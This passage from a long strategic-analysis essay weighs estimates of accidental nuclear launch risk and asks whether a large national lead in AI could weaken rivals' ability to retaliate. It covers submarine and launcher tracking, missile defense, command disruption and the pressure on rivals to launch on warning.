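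Barrett, Baum and Hostetler produced the most complete estimate. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a failure, and assumed that false alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers from a range of plausible values. Their main assumptions were:

- Serious false alarms occur about as often as they did in the United States from 1977 to 1983, when there were either none or two a year.
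- A crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis begins in any year with a probability between 0 and 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, and lasts 13 to 30 days.
- Both countries want confirmation from two kinds of sensor in quiet times but may act on one in a crisis.
- In a crisis, the chance that leaders would launch on a serious false alarm could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely.

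They also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but it contributed far less than ordinary false alarms.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | If leaders might launch at any time | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Range containing 90 percent of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

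In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom, and this spread is more informative than the mean or the median. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of the runs gave a very high risk.

Crises account for about half of the mean risk, although under these assumptions the two countries would spend less than 0.2 percent of the time in a crisis. A crisis would occur about once in 37 years, so a mean risk from crises of 1 percent a year implies that each one has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending in a mistaken launch. This seems too high, and it comes mostly from the last assumption on the list, which amounts to an average launch chance of one half. That average assumes complete ignorance of what leaders would do. If they would launch on only one such alarm in a hundred, the risk from crises would fall by a factor of 50, to about 0.02 percent a year.

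The estimate for quiet times depends on a single event. Barrett and his colleagues count the Norwegian rocket as one occasion when a leader considered launching and did not, and from this their method gives an average launch chance of one third. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never faced a decision about launching, there are no such occasions, and the same method gives one half. Removing the most alarming incident in the Russian record would therefore increase the estimated chance that a leader would launch. The method is mathematically sound, but the historical evidence contributes little to its estimates.

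Podvig's account of Soviet procedure could also lower the estimate, because the model treats Russian and American procedures as equivalent. If Russian leaders would wait for explosions, a false alarm on their side could not by itself cause a launch, and the estimated risk would fall by roughly half.

Other estimates are similar. Martin Hellman, whose *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* proposes borrowing methods from nuclear power and spaceflight, puts the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia from all causes at around 1 percent a year. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) used Bayes' rule to estimate the combined chance of nuclear war from crises, false alarms and conventional wars at more than 50 percent over the previous 66 years, or about 1 percent a year if spread evenly.

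The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Barrett and his colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. The estimates also cover different things. If Hellman's 1 percent for all causes and the 0.9 percent median for false alarms were both right, almost none of the risk would come from deliberate attacks or from conventional wars that escalated. In a later study of how misinterpretation could lead to war, RAND found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

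### What decades without a launch can show

No accidental launch has happened, which is the obvious objection to the higher estimates and does rule out very high risks. Barrett and his colleagues took 1975 as the start of the modern warning systems and calculated that 37 years without a launch made a yearly risk above about 8 percent implausible. Extending the same calculation to the end of 2026 lowers the limit to about 6 percent.

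Below that limit, the record says much less, as the chance of surviving 51 years shows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 51 years without a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1 in 110 | 63% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 97% |

The last two rows use the risks from the opening illustration. The higher risk is 18 times the lower, but a clean record is only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk. Someone who first thought the two equally plausible should now favor the lower one by about three to two.

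Some steps have also been tested far better than others. In 18 months, American officers held 3,850 conferences and never needed to call the president, which is good evidence that the early filters work in ordinary conditions. Only one incident, in 1995, may have tested whether a leader would launch on a false warning.

Most of those fifty years were quiet. The Cuban missile crisis came before the modern warning systems, and although 1983 was tense, the two countries have not had as dangerous an open confrontation since. The record is therefore fairly weak evidence about the few weeks of crisis when, by Bayes' rule, false alarms are hardest to dismiss. China's warning satellites are new, so it has even less experience. Five years without a mistaken launch would, by the same test, rule out only a yearly risk above about 45 percent.

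## What AI could do to a rival's ability to retaliate

An AI leader is a state whose AI is far enough ahead of its rivals' to give it military advantages they cannot soon match. Such a state might try to use its lead against a rival's nuclear forces. Finding more of the rival's weapons, delaying its launch orders and intercepting its missiles would each reduce the number of warheads that reach their targets. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s an AI leader might do all of this well enough to attack without suffering serious retaliation.

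### The case that a large lead could break deterrence

According to Pimpale, an attacker must at the same time stop the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever is left, and overcome the general revulsion against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks this is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. AI that did most of the design, testing and paperwork in military engineering could make satellites, missiles and interceptors about ten times cheaper. A rival without such AI would still pay the old price for every new silo or submarine.

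In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending costs more than attacking. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defending becomes cheaper. But that requires a hundredfold drop, and the forecast tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Defending would again cost more if each warhead required two interceptors or the attacker added a few cheap decoys.

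Even a tenfold fall in cost is hard to justify from Pimpale's own evidence, the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31 to 51 percent, mostly for building and launching rockets. They would have to cut those production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths to reach a tenth of the original total. Pimpale answers that many components are expensive for the same reason as the rockets. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. This argument is good for specialized electronics but weaker for welding and launch crews.

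The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that a disarming strike alone would work, but considers a strike combined with missile defense more plausible, because the defense would only have to stop the weapons that survived the strike. It expects China to adapt in time because China has its own AI industry, and considers Russia more exposed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether even AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would break deterrence. They point out that bombs and missiles can run on technology from the 1940s and 1950s, which leaves less for a clever adversary to interfere with.

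### Better software and new hardware

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued against the idea that AI would undermine a rival's ability to retaliate in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They distinguish AI that analyzes intelligence a state already collects from projects that require new equipment in space or at sea. A state could suddenly improve its analysis, and its rivals might not notice. But if it had to build thousands of new satellites, rivals would see them and have years to respond during construction.

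Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If the advantage comes faster, rivals are vulnerable for a time. Very rapid AI progress would make such periods more likely, although armed forces would still need time to test the new systems and rewrite their plans. The most dangerous breakthrough would therefore be one that needed no new hardware, because the country leading in AI could use it before its rivals knew about it. A breakthrough in finding mobile launchers comes closest to this.

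### Finding mobile launchers

The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could use existing photographs, including those of Chinese military parades, to learn what launchers look like, and could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bombard.

But an attacker has to know where the launchers are at a given moment, and cameras cannot reliably show this. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that darkness and cloud leave the ground visible to cameras only about 30 percent of the time. When they checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases, all four were visible at once less than 1 percent of the time. Continuous tracking requires radar satellites. Small commercial ones cost $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each of the large military ones that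 the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. But the small ones cover ground about a hundred times more slowly, so the price of watching a given area has fallen by half at most.

The software must then distinguish launchers from ordinary traffic. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a program that mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. A second look helps only if it produces different mistakes, but a truck that resembles a launcher in one image will probably resemble one in the next. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked exactly like a common semi-truck from the outside.

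In a U.S. Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a program that recognized missiles did well until testers changed the sensor's angle and showed it several missiles instead of one. It was then right about 25 percent of the time while estimating its own accuracy at 90 percent. AI has improved enormously since then, but it still has to learn from data. A rival can keep its best disguises out of peacetime exercises, so an attacker might discover them only during the attack.

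A mobile launcher can survive even after it is found, because a long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive and the launcher can drive away in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying a launcher with a choice of roads would take at least several dozen warheads, so destroying a hundred could take several thousand. Sending missiles new coordinates in flight would reduce the number, but it would also give the defender a chance to interfere with them, which is why American nuclear missiles do not receive information after launch.

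The countermeasures can be crude. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy adds driving faster, which also makes accidents more likely. If a mobile launcher is loaded and in firing position, a country could fire its missile on warning, as it could with a silo missile, but it can usually move the launcher instead, which is safer. If the attacker could track the launcher throughout the move, moving it would no longer help, and the country would gain as much from firing early as it would with a silo missile.

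### Tracking submarines

An AI leader could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellite radar and underwater drones to find submarines. Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines and that lasers could find submarines as deep as 200 meters in clear weather. However, Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could keep following a submarine once it is found.

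Physics makes submarines hard to detect. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimeters, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. Fetter and Sankaran say that a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 meters leaves no detectable waves. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred meters away, and a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit might do so from ten kilometers.

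American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers and still reach Russia. Even with a sensor that worked reliably at five kilometers, scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones in constant flight or 100,000 underwater ones. A submarine moving at five knots covers about 220 kilometers a day, so each scan would have to find it again. Very cheap manufacturing might make such a fleet affordable, but the fleet would still be easy to notice.

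Chinese and Russian submarines generally stay closer to home, so an attacker has less water to search, but its drones must operate within reach of the defender's ships and aircraft. Narrow straits are the best places for new sensors. The defender can respond by jamming, playing recorded submarine noise and deploying its own sensors. Winter-Levy cites a recent paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another 20 years.

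The attacker also has to destroy all of the rival's submarines. Suppose the rival has six at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all six is only 74 percent, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Launching on warning cannot save submarines that are already sunk. But if leaders lost contact with several submarines in a crisis, they might conclude that an attack had begun and become more willing to fire their silo missiles at the next alarm.

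### Disrupting command

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states have put bunkers about 700 meters underground, where AI makes little difference because the rock above protects them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help stop the order, and the hardest to assess.

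Goldstein and Salib write that American nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, though they accept that the systems carrying launch orders might be vulnerable. Fetter and Sankaran describe one such weakness, an electronic back door the Pentagon found in the 1990s through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. AI can now find software flaws much faster, as Anthropic's Mythos model has shown, but defenders can also use AI to find and repair them.

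The main obstacle is that an attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, because the rival might notice and think a war was starting. The attacker could use a simulation instead, but it would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Cyberattacks may also work only once. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting, and none of the more than 100 later attacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated.

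A delay is easier to achieve than complete paralysis, and it would do the most harm to a state that relied on launch on warning. American leaders have at best 13 to 18 minutes after radar confirms a Russian attack, and a ten-minute delay in communications would use up most of that time. A state that planned to ride out the attack could send its order to retaliate ten minutes late and lose very little.

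Launching on warning is therefore a poor answer to command disruption, although leaders who expect to lose communications soon may want to send the order while they can. Orders that outlast the leaders offer better protection. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. Goldstein and Salib fear that threatened governments would go further and build systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps canceling the launch. A broken cancellation link could then start a war even without a false alarm.

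### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Golden Dome, the American missile defense program, is the largest current attempt to improve interception. President Trump's January 2025 order called for protection against every kind of missile attack by any adversary. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, announced narrower priorities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against a strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The second, due in 2035, depends on technology still being developed.

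Golden Dome's software is so far further along than its weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the command software and the links between sensors and interceptors. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for 2027, nearly all of it through a special budget bill, but in November Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

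Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts it at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO priced the comprehensive system in Trump's order, however, and the Pentagon refused to brief it on the actual design. Most of the difference probably comes from the interceptors in orbit, which would hit a missile in the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning. Satellites keep circling the Earth, so very few are close enough at any moment. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports the CBO's estimate that engaging ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites. The satellites would also sink in the thin upper atmosphere and need replacing after about five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),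 so maintaining the fleet would mean building more than 1,500 a year.

AI could help interceptors predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys, though it would have to learn about decoys from tests that rivals can hide or falsify. Cheaper manufacturing would matter more. If an AI leader could build the satellites for a tenth of the price, the budget office's sum would buy about 78,000, enough to engage roughly 100 missiles at once. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future, and at present costs they are surely right.

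Stopping the few missiles that survive a first strike is easier, and Lamb and Grego list such "ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that some experts want to be able to stop. If the surviving missiles were launched one or two at a time over several hours, more satellites would keep moving into range, and a fleet able to engage ten missiles at once might engage far more than ten in total. Launching on warning avoids this problem, as would launching the surviving missiles together after an attack, if the command system could still coordinate them.

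Rivals have other ways to get past an interceptor fleet, including gliders that fly too low for space-based defenses to hit. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. A country does not have to launch such weapons within minutes of a warning, so they preserve its ability to retaliate without making a false alarm more dangerous.

### How complete a strike would have to be

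According to Winter-Levy, experts disagree about whether destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons would achieve much. Most academics think the remaining 10 percent would still do intolerable damage, so the attacker would gain no usable advantage. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

If a tenth of China's roughly 600 warheads survived a first strike, about 60 would remain. If missile defenses then stopped nine in ten of those, six would arrive. Supporters of damage limitation are right that the difference between 60 and six matters, and Pimpale's case depends on combining imperfect measures like these. But six is an average, and the attacker would be risking its cities on two untested 90 percent figures. A single undetected submarine could make the estimate far too low.

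Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that no state can rehearse an attack on all of another's submarines, launchers and silos at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The Air Force program that was so wrong about its own accuracy suggests that the president should not. More capable AI might estimate its own reliability more accurately, but it still would not make a full rehearsal possible.

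Their argument that a rival would adapt is weaker if the AI leader advances very fast. Netting and decoys need no advanced technology, but the rival has to realize it needs them, and the Soviet navy took years to respond to American tracking of its submarines. On present evidence, an attack that left a major nuclear power unable to retaliate remains unlikely. It is more likely that a rival facing an AI leader would gradually lose the weapons that are easiest to find but keep a few that the attacker could not be sure of destroying.

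### When launching early would help

A state's ability to retaliate depends heavily on the kind of threat it faces. The table shows this for the state in the earlier example, which has 300 silo missiles and 100 mobile ones. In the first row, as in that example, the weaker attacker leaves the state with 80 missiles, and its defenses stop half the warheads. Each later row differs from the first only by the change described.

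| What the attacker gains from AI | Warheads arriving if the state waits | Warheads arriving if it launches on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | about 160 |
| It finds most mobile launchers, so that only 5 survive | about 18 | about 138 |
| Its defenses can stop 75 warheads and no more | 5 | about 245 |
| Both of these | 0 | about 200 |
| Its defenses stop 99 percent of any number | about 1 | about 3 |
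| It blocks all launch orders before the alarm | 0 | 0 |
| It blinds the warning sensors without being noticed | 40 | 40, since no warning comes |

Early launch is most valuable in the fourth row, where better tracking and a limited defense leave the state unable to retaliate if it waits. This combination is also the most realistic kind of progress for an AI leader, because software can improve tracking before anybody can build a defense against a full salvo. Early launch doesn't help against a nearly perfect defense, blocked orders or blinded sensors. A state that feared those would do better to invest in other means of delivery or in command links that survive an attack.

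An attacker can also try to shorten the warning time by firing submarine missiles from close by or by using gliders that maneuver through the atmosphere. Gliders are no faster than missiles on a flattened path, but radar detects them late. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that in a Russian glider attack on American silos, the president would have two minutes to decide after radar confirmation, compared with 14 for ordinary warheads. The United States could regain some of that time by letting a second set of infrared satellites confirm the attack, but it would then be relying on one kind of sensor.

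### When the warning sensors themselves come under attack

Any state planning to disarm a rival that launches on warning has a strong reason to disable the rival's warning system first. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over such a system outright, but could find flaws that "confuse, delay, or reduce confidence" in it. The rival knows that an attacker would want to disable its warning system, so it may treat any interference with its sensors as the start of an attack.

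Suppose leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack in a given hour at one in a thousand, and a warning satellite stops working. If an attacker would disable a satellite in half of all attacks, while faults and other causes do so in one hour out of a thousand, the chance that an attack is under way rises to about one in three. If a radar as reliable as the warning system in the earlier example then reports missiles, leaders would be more than 99.9 percent sure. The radar could still be wrong, and leaders could no longer check its report against data from the satellite.

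The interference may have had nothing to do with nuclear war. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of China attacking American warning satellites during a regional war because the satellites also help defend American forces against conventional missiles. Officials in Washington could mistake this for an attempt to blind the country before a nuclear strike. If the fighting made satellite losses a hundred times as common, the silent satellite would raise the chance of a nuclear attack only to about half a percent, but officers would have to know why China had attacked it to reach that estimate.

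Spying creates a similar problem, because software planted to read a rival's warning data may look much like software planted to corrupt it. In 1979 and 1980, American officers dismissed false attacks that appeared on their displays because they trusted the data directly from the sensors. If they had just found an intruder in the sensor network, they would have had much less reason to believe that no missiles were coming.

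Fetter and Sankaran expect large fleets of small warning satellites, which would reduce the danger because losing one or two would neither blind a state nor be strong evidence of an attack. Until a rival has such a fleet, a state that leads in AI and breaks into the rival's warning network only to watch could cause the launch it most wants to prevent.

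## Whether rivals of an AI leader would adopt launch on warning

The argument that a lead in AI would push rivals toward launch on warning depends on six claims:

1. The AI leader becomes able to limit the damage from a rival's retaliation, or seems to.
2. The rival notices.
3. The rival decides that slower ways of protecting its retaliation would come too late.
4. Launching early would save enough weapons to matter.
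5. The rival has the sensors, ready missiles and command links to launch in time.
6. Mistaken launches become more likely.

If each of the six claims had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 26 percent. The claims are not quite independent, because a fast advance in AI would increase the leader's advantage and leave the rival less time to respond.

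The weakest claim is that rivals would consider slower remedies inadequate. Governments that doubted their ability to retaliate have usually worked on several remedies at once, and some of the quick ones do not involve launching early. The claim that launching early would save useful forces is much stronger for Russia and China, which both have many missiles in silos.

Russia and China may already be able to launch on warning, so for them adopting it would mostly mean relying on it more. They could keep more warheads on their missiles, act on warnings from one kind of sensor instead of two, or let officers begin preparing a launch before the leaders have met. These steps need little new equipment, and foreign governments might not detect them. Cheng thinks China is likely adopting early-warning counterstrike but is unsure how much verification China will require or how much authority it will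 delegate.

### A lead that only looks decisive

In 2017 RAND held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on them to argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. For example, a system for tracking mobile launchers is destabilizing as soon as a rival thinks it works, whether or not it does.

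Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. This is probably because a rival facing a nearly effective system could still launch its weapons before losing them. In the earlier example, too, early launch was most tempting when the attacker had very good counterforce but defenses that a large salvo could still beat.

The workshops also showed that beliefs about AI can differ between professions. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on programs that learn to produce convincing fakes, argued that an adversary can fool most machine-learning systems, so states could use this weakness to hide their launchers. The second group may well have understood the technology better, but governments mostly take advice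 on nuclear posture from people like those in the first.

Geist and Lohn point out that a rival who fears a disarming strike may give way in a crisis even if nobody explicitly threatens it. An AI leader could therefore benefit from that fear without attacking. Preparing for early launch makes the rival harder to intimidate, so it has a reason to prepare even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

The leader can also alarm states it did not have in mind. For example, the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China fear that the same technology could later work against them.

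### Chinese writing on American AI

Chinese researchers were worried about American AI before there was any public evidence that it could disarm China. In November 2026 The New York Times published correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Buckley found military researchers warning that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

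Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could compress its nuclear decision-making "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". This decision time is separate from the 90 seconds that Chinese satellites reportedly need to detect a missile launch, a Pentagon figure that Erickson (2025) repeats. A faster American decision would not give China less time to react to missiles already in flight, because the missiles would fly no faster.

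A faster decision to strike could make a difference to mobile launchers. Suppose American forces find a launcher, take 15 minutes to decide, and fire a missile that flies for 30 minutes. The launcher has 45 minutes to drive away. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the launcher has only 31.5 minutes. The area it could have reached grows with the square of the time, so American forces would have to cover only about half as much ground.

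The figure is doubtful as a forecast of American behavior. Software could sort data and prepare options in seconds, but it would not make a president any quicker to choose one. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon also promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But Chinese planners may not believe that promise, and they could reasonably plan for a faster opponent than they expect.

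The worry also predates the current generation of AI. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites Chinese articles from 2019 and 2020 on how AI could increase the risk of nuclear war. Chinese analysts warn that American surveillance could expose launch sites on land and at sea to conventional as well as nuclear attack, and that AI could improve the missile defenses that surviving missiles would face. Early launch helps a state with silos most when its rival has both better tracking and a limited missile defense. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts see even the United States' use of AI in its own nuclear command system as a threat to China's ability to retaliate.

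China has a further reason to fear better surveillance. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China's small arsenal could hardly have survived an attack, so for a long time China relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping others unsure how many weapons it had. Software that counts launchers in satellite images would weaken that protection even if it could not track any launcher in real time.

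These writings show what Chinese researchers think, and their leaders may be less worried. People who study a threat also have some reason to emphasize it. But Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, told The New York Times that Beijing is very concerned about the risks. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. There is therefore fairly good evidence that China has noticed the threat.

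China could still miss the most important American advance in AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, but accepts that a sudden improvement in algorithms could take it by surprise. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field. If China did not notice an American breakthrough, it would have no reason to change its nuclear posture and would be more vulnerable than it thought. China could therefore move toward early launch in response to an exaggerated American lead, but might not do so in response to a real one that was kept secret.

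### What else a rival could do

The table compares the main responses. The last column gives the best-known attempts at each.

| Response | How soon it could help | How the AI leader might undo it | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Years | More accurate weapons and more interceptors | China |
| Mobile launchers | Years to build, hours or days to disperse | Better tracking | The Soviet Union, Russia and China |
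| Decoys, netting and more frequent moves | Weeks to months | Software that learns to recognize them | The Soviet Union, with disguised launchers |
| Submarines | A decade or more | Underwater drones | The United States; China is building more |
| New delivery systems | Often a decade or more | New defenses | Russia |
| Delegated retaliation | At once | False or blocked signals | The United States, for emergencies |
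| Automated retaliation | Years | False or blocked signals | The Soviet Union considered it |
| Sabotage of the leader's AI | Days to months for a cyberattack | Better security and scattered data centers | No known case meant to protect nuclear forces |
| A bargain | Months to years | Breaking it once the lead is large enough | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| Launch on warning | Almost at once if sensors and ready missiles exist, otherwise years | Attacks on the sensors | The United States and probably Russia and China, as an option |

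These responses can reinforce each other, because a state that builds more silos in response to an AI leader also makes early launch more attractive. Suppose an attack destroys 95 percent of the state's silo missiles and the attacker's defenses stop 80 percent of the warheads the state launches. With one warhead per missile, each additional 100 silo missiles add one arriving warhead if the state waits and 18 if it launches 90 percent of them on warning.

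China is trying most of the hardware remedies. Kristensen and colleagues report that it is building a new class of missile submarine as well as more of its current ones, and has given some of its bombers a nuclear mission with an air-launched ballistic missile. China could send up the bombers during an alarm and recall them if the alarm proved false.

New delivery systems take longer. Russian television showed plans for Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, in November 2015, and Russia is still developing it. Geist and Lohn describe it as an attempt to use AI to protect Russia's ability to retaliate, because a torpedo crossing an ocean would be hard to communicate with and would have to avoid American defenses by itself. A rival can therefore use its own AI to make its retaliation more secure without having to fire sooner.

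Rivals could also address the source of the problem by sabotaging the leader's AI development. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would forcibly stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks on its data centers and then perhaps with missiles. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose most of its power if the United States built superintelligence first. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

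These are one person's guesses about superintelligence, and AI that was merely good at finding missile launchers would probably provoke a weaker reaction. Chinese leaders might also expect to catch up by copying American models, or disagree about when an American project had become dangerous enough to attack. Sabotage could also make launch on warning more dangerous. Leaders who had just damaged American data centers would expect the United States to retaliate, so they would be more likely to believe the next missile alarm. They might also have put their missiles on alert before the sabotage.

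A bargain would be safer, but it is hard to make with a state that expects its lead to grow. Delaney notes that a promise the United States made before it had an overwhelming advantage might not bind it afterward. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study found that China's leaders also want better political relations with Washington first. Wired-Gov's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), an expert comment from before the May 2026 summit, suggested that the two presidents could still usefully discuss how AI might lead to nuclear escalation.

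### The American, Soviet and Chinese records

The American record gives some support to the idea that slow remedies make early launch attractive. In 1979, with a mobile missile still years away, planners added a launch-on-warning option, which Brown saw as an interim measure. Because the United States also had missile submarines, no president had to rely on the option, but it remains more than four decades later. If fear of AI led a rival to add a similar option, the rival might also keep it after the fear proved exaggerated.

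The Soviet Union had much better reasons for doubt, and it planned for earlier launch. But it also built forces and command links, including Perimeter, that made it safer to wait. If Podvig is right, even severe doubt was not enough to make Soviet leaders depend on radar and satellite data.

Geist and Lohn describe a Russian case that more closely fits the argument that better tracking leads to earlier launch. Around 2000, Russia expected to depend on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo missiles it had inherited. Then its leaders began to fear that the United States could find the mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think this fear led Russia to plan on launching during an American attack instead of riding it out, and to invest in Sarmat, a new heavy silo-based missile.

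The evidence for it is mostly indirect, though. Russia may have wanted Sarmat for other reasons, such as carrying enough warheads and decoys to get past American defenses. Russia also planned a system called Mozyr to make attacking warheads explode a short distance from the silo, which would help only if some missiles were still in their silos when the attack arrived. Podvig, who has studied the command system more closely, thinks Russian practice has changed little.

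China's shift toward launch on warning began too early for recent AI to have caused it. The textbook that described early-warning counterstrike came out in 2013, and the government's 2015 white paper prioritized early warning and rapid response, according to the Jamestown Foundation. American precision weapons and missile defenses had already given China reason to worry about its ability to retaliate. This history supports the broader claim that fear of counterforce moves states toward earlier launch, and AI would add to the fear China already has.

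The three governments therefore moved toward launching earlier when they thought their missiles were vulnerable, and also built forces that could wait. An AI leader's rivals would probably do the same if they had the time.

### When the advance is too fast for hardware

If a government expects the AI leader to be able to find most of its mobile launchers in 15 years, it has time to build submarines, bury its command posts deeper and develop new weapons. If it expects this in two years, it has time for little of that, but it can still put warheads on missiles it already has, disperse its launchers, delegate authority, sabotage the leader's AI or change its rules for launching.

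Several of these quick responses would remove safeguards. Storing warheads apart from their missiles protects against accidents, and requiring a second sensor or an order from the capital protects against mistakes. A government can drop any of these safeguards much faster than it can build a submarine. The speed of the leader's advance may therefore matter more to the risk of accidental war than its eventual size, because a slow advance gives rivals time to buy forces that can safely wait before launching.

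Decoys and netting are cheap and fairly quick to deploy, and they do not make a mistaken launch more likely. A government would adopt launch on warning before trying them only if it thought they would fail, or if it had already put most of its warheads in silos, where hiding them does little good.

A state without a warning system would also take much longer to adopt launch on warning. The Soviet Union did not have a full set of warning radars and satellites until more than a decade after its leaders first considered the policy. China called for better early warning in 2015, and nine years later the Pentagon said only that China had probably moved closer to an early-warning counterstrike capability. A state that began building a warning system from nothing when it noticed a rival's AI lead could easily be ten years too late. It might get warning data from an ally, but it would then have to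 trust that ally with the decision to start a nuclear war.

China has most of the sensors but may have few missiles ready to fire. Kristensen (2026) puts the number of warheads on Chinese missiles at about 34 in January 2026, with considerable uncertainty. The estimate rests partly on the possibility that submarines on patrol carry armed missiles, so fewer than 34 could be in silos. But more than 100 silos already contain missiles. Putting warheads on those missiles would greatly increase the number China could launch on warning, and would probably take far less time than filling the remaining silos.

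North Korea and Pakistan have no missile-warning satellites of their own. If an AI leader threatened their forces, they could delegate launch authority much sooner than they could build a warning system. The argument about launch on warning fails for them, but an AI lead could still increase the risk of accidental war, because more people could launch nuclear weapons.

### Whether insecure states would automate

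Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Automation offers speed and endurance but may be less reliable. A state that can safely wait has little need for the speed, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders may accept the lower reliability.

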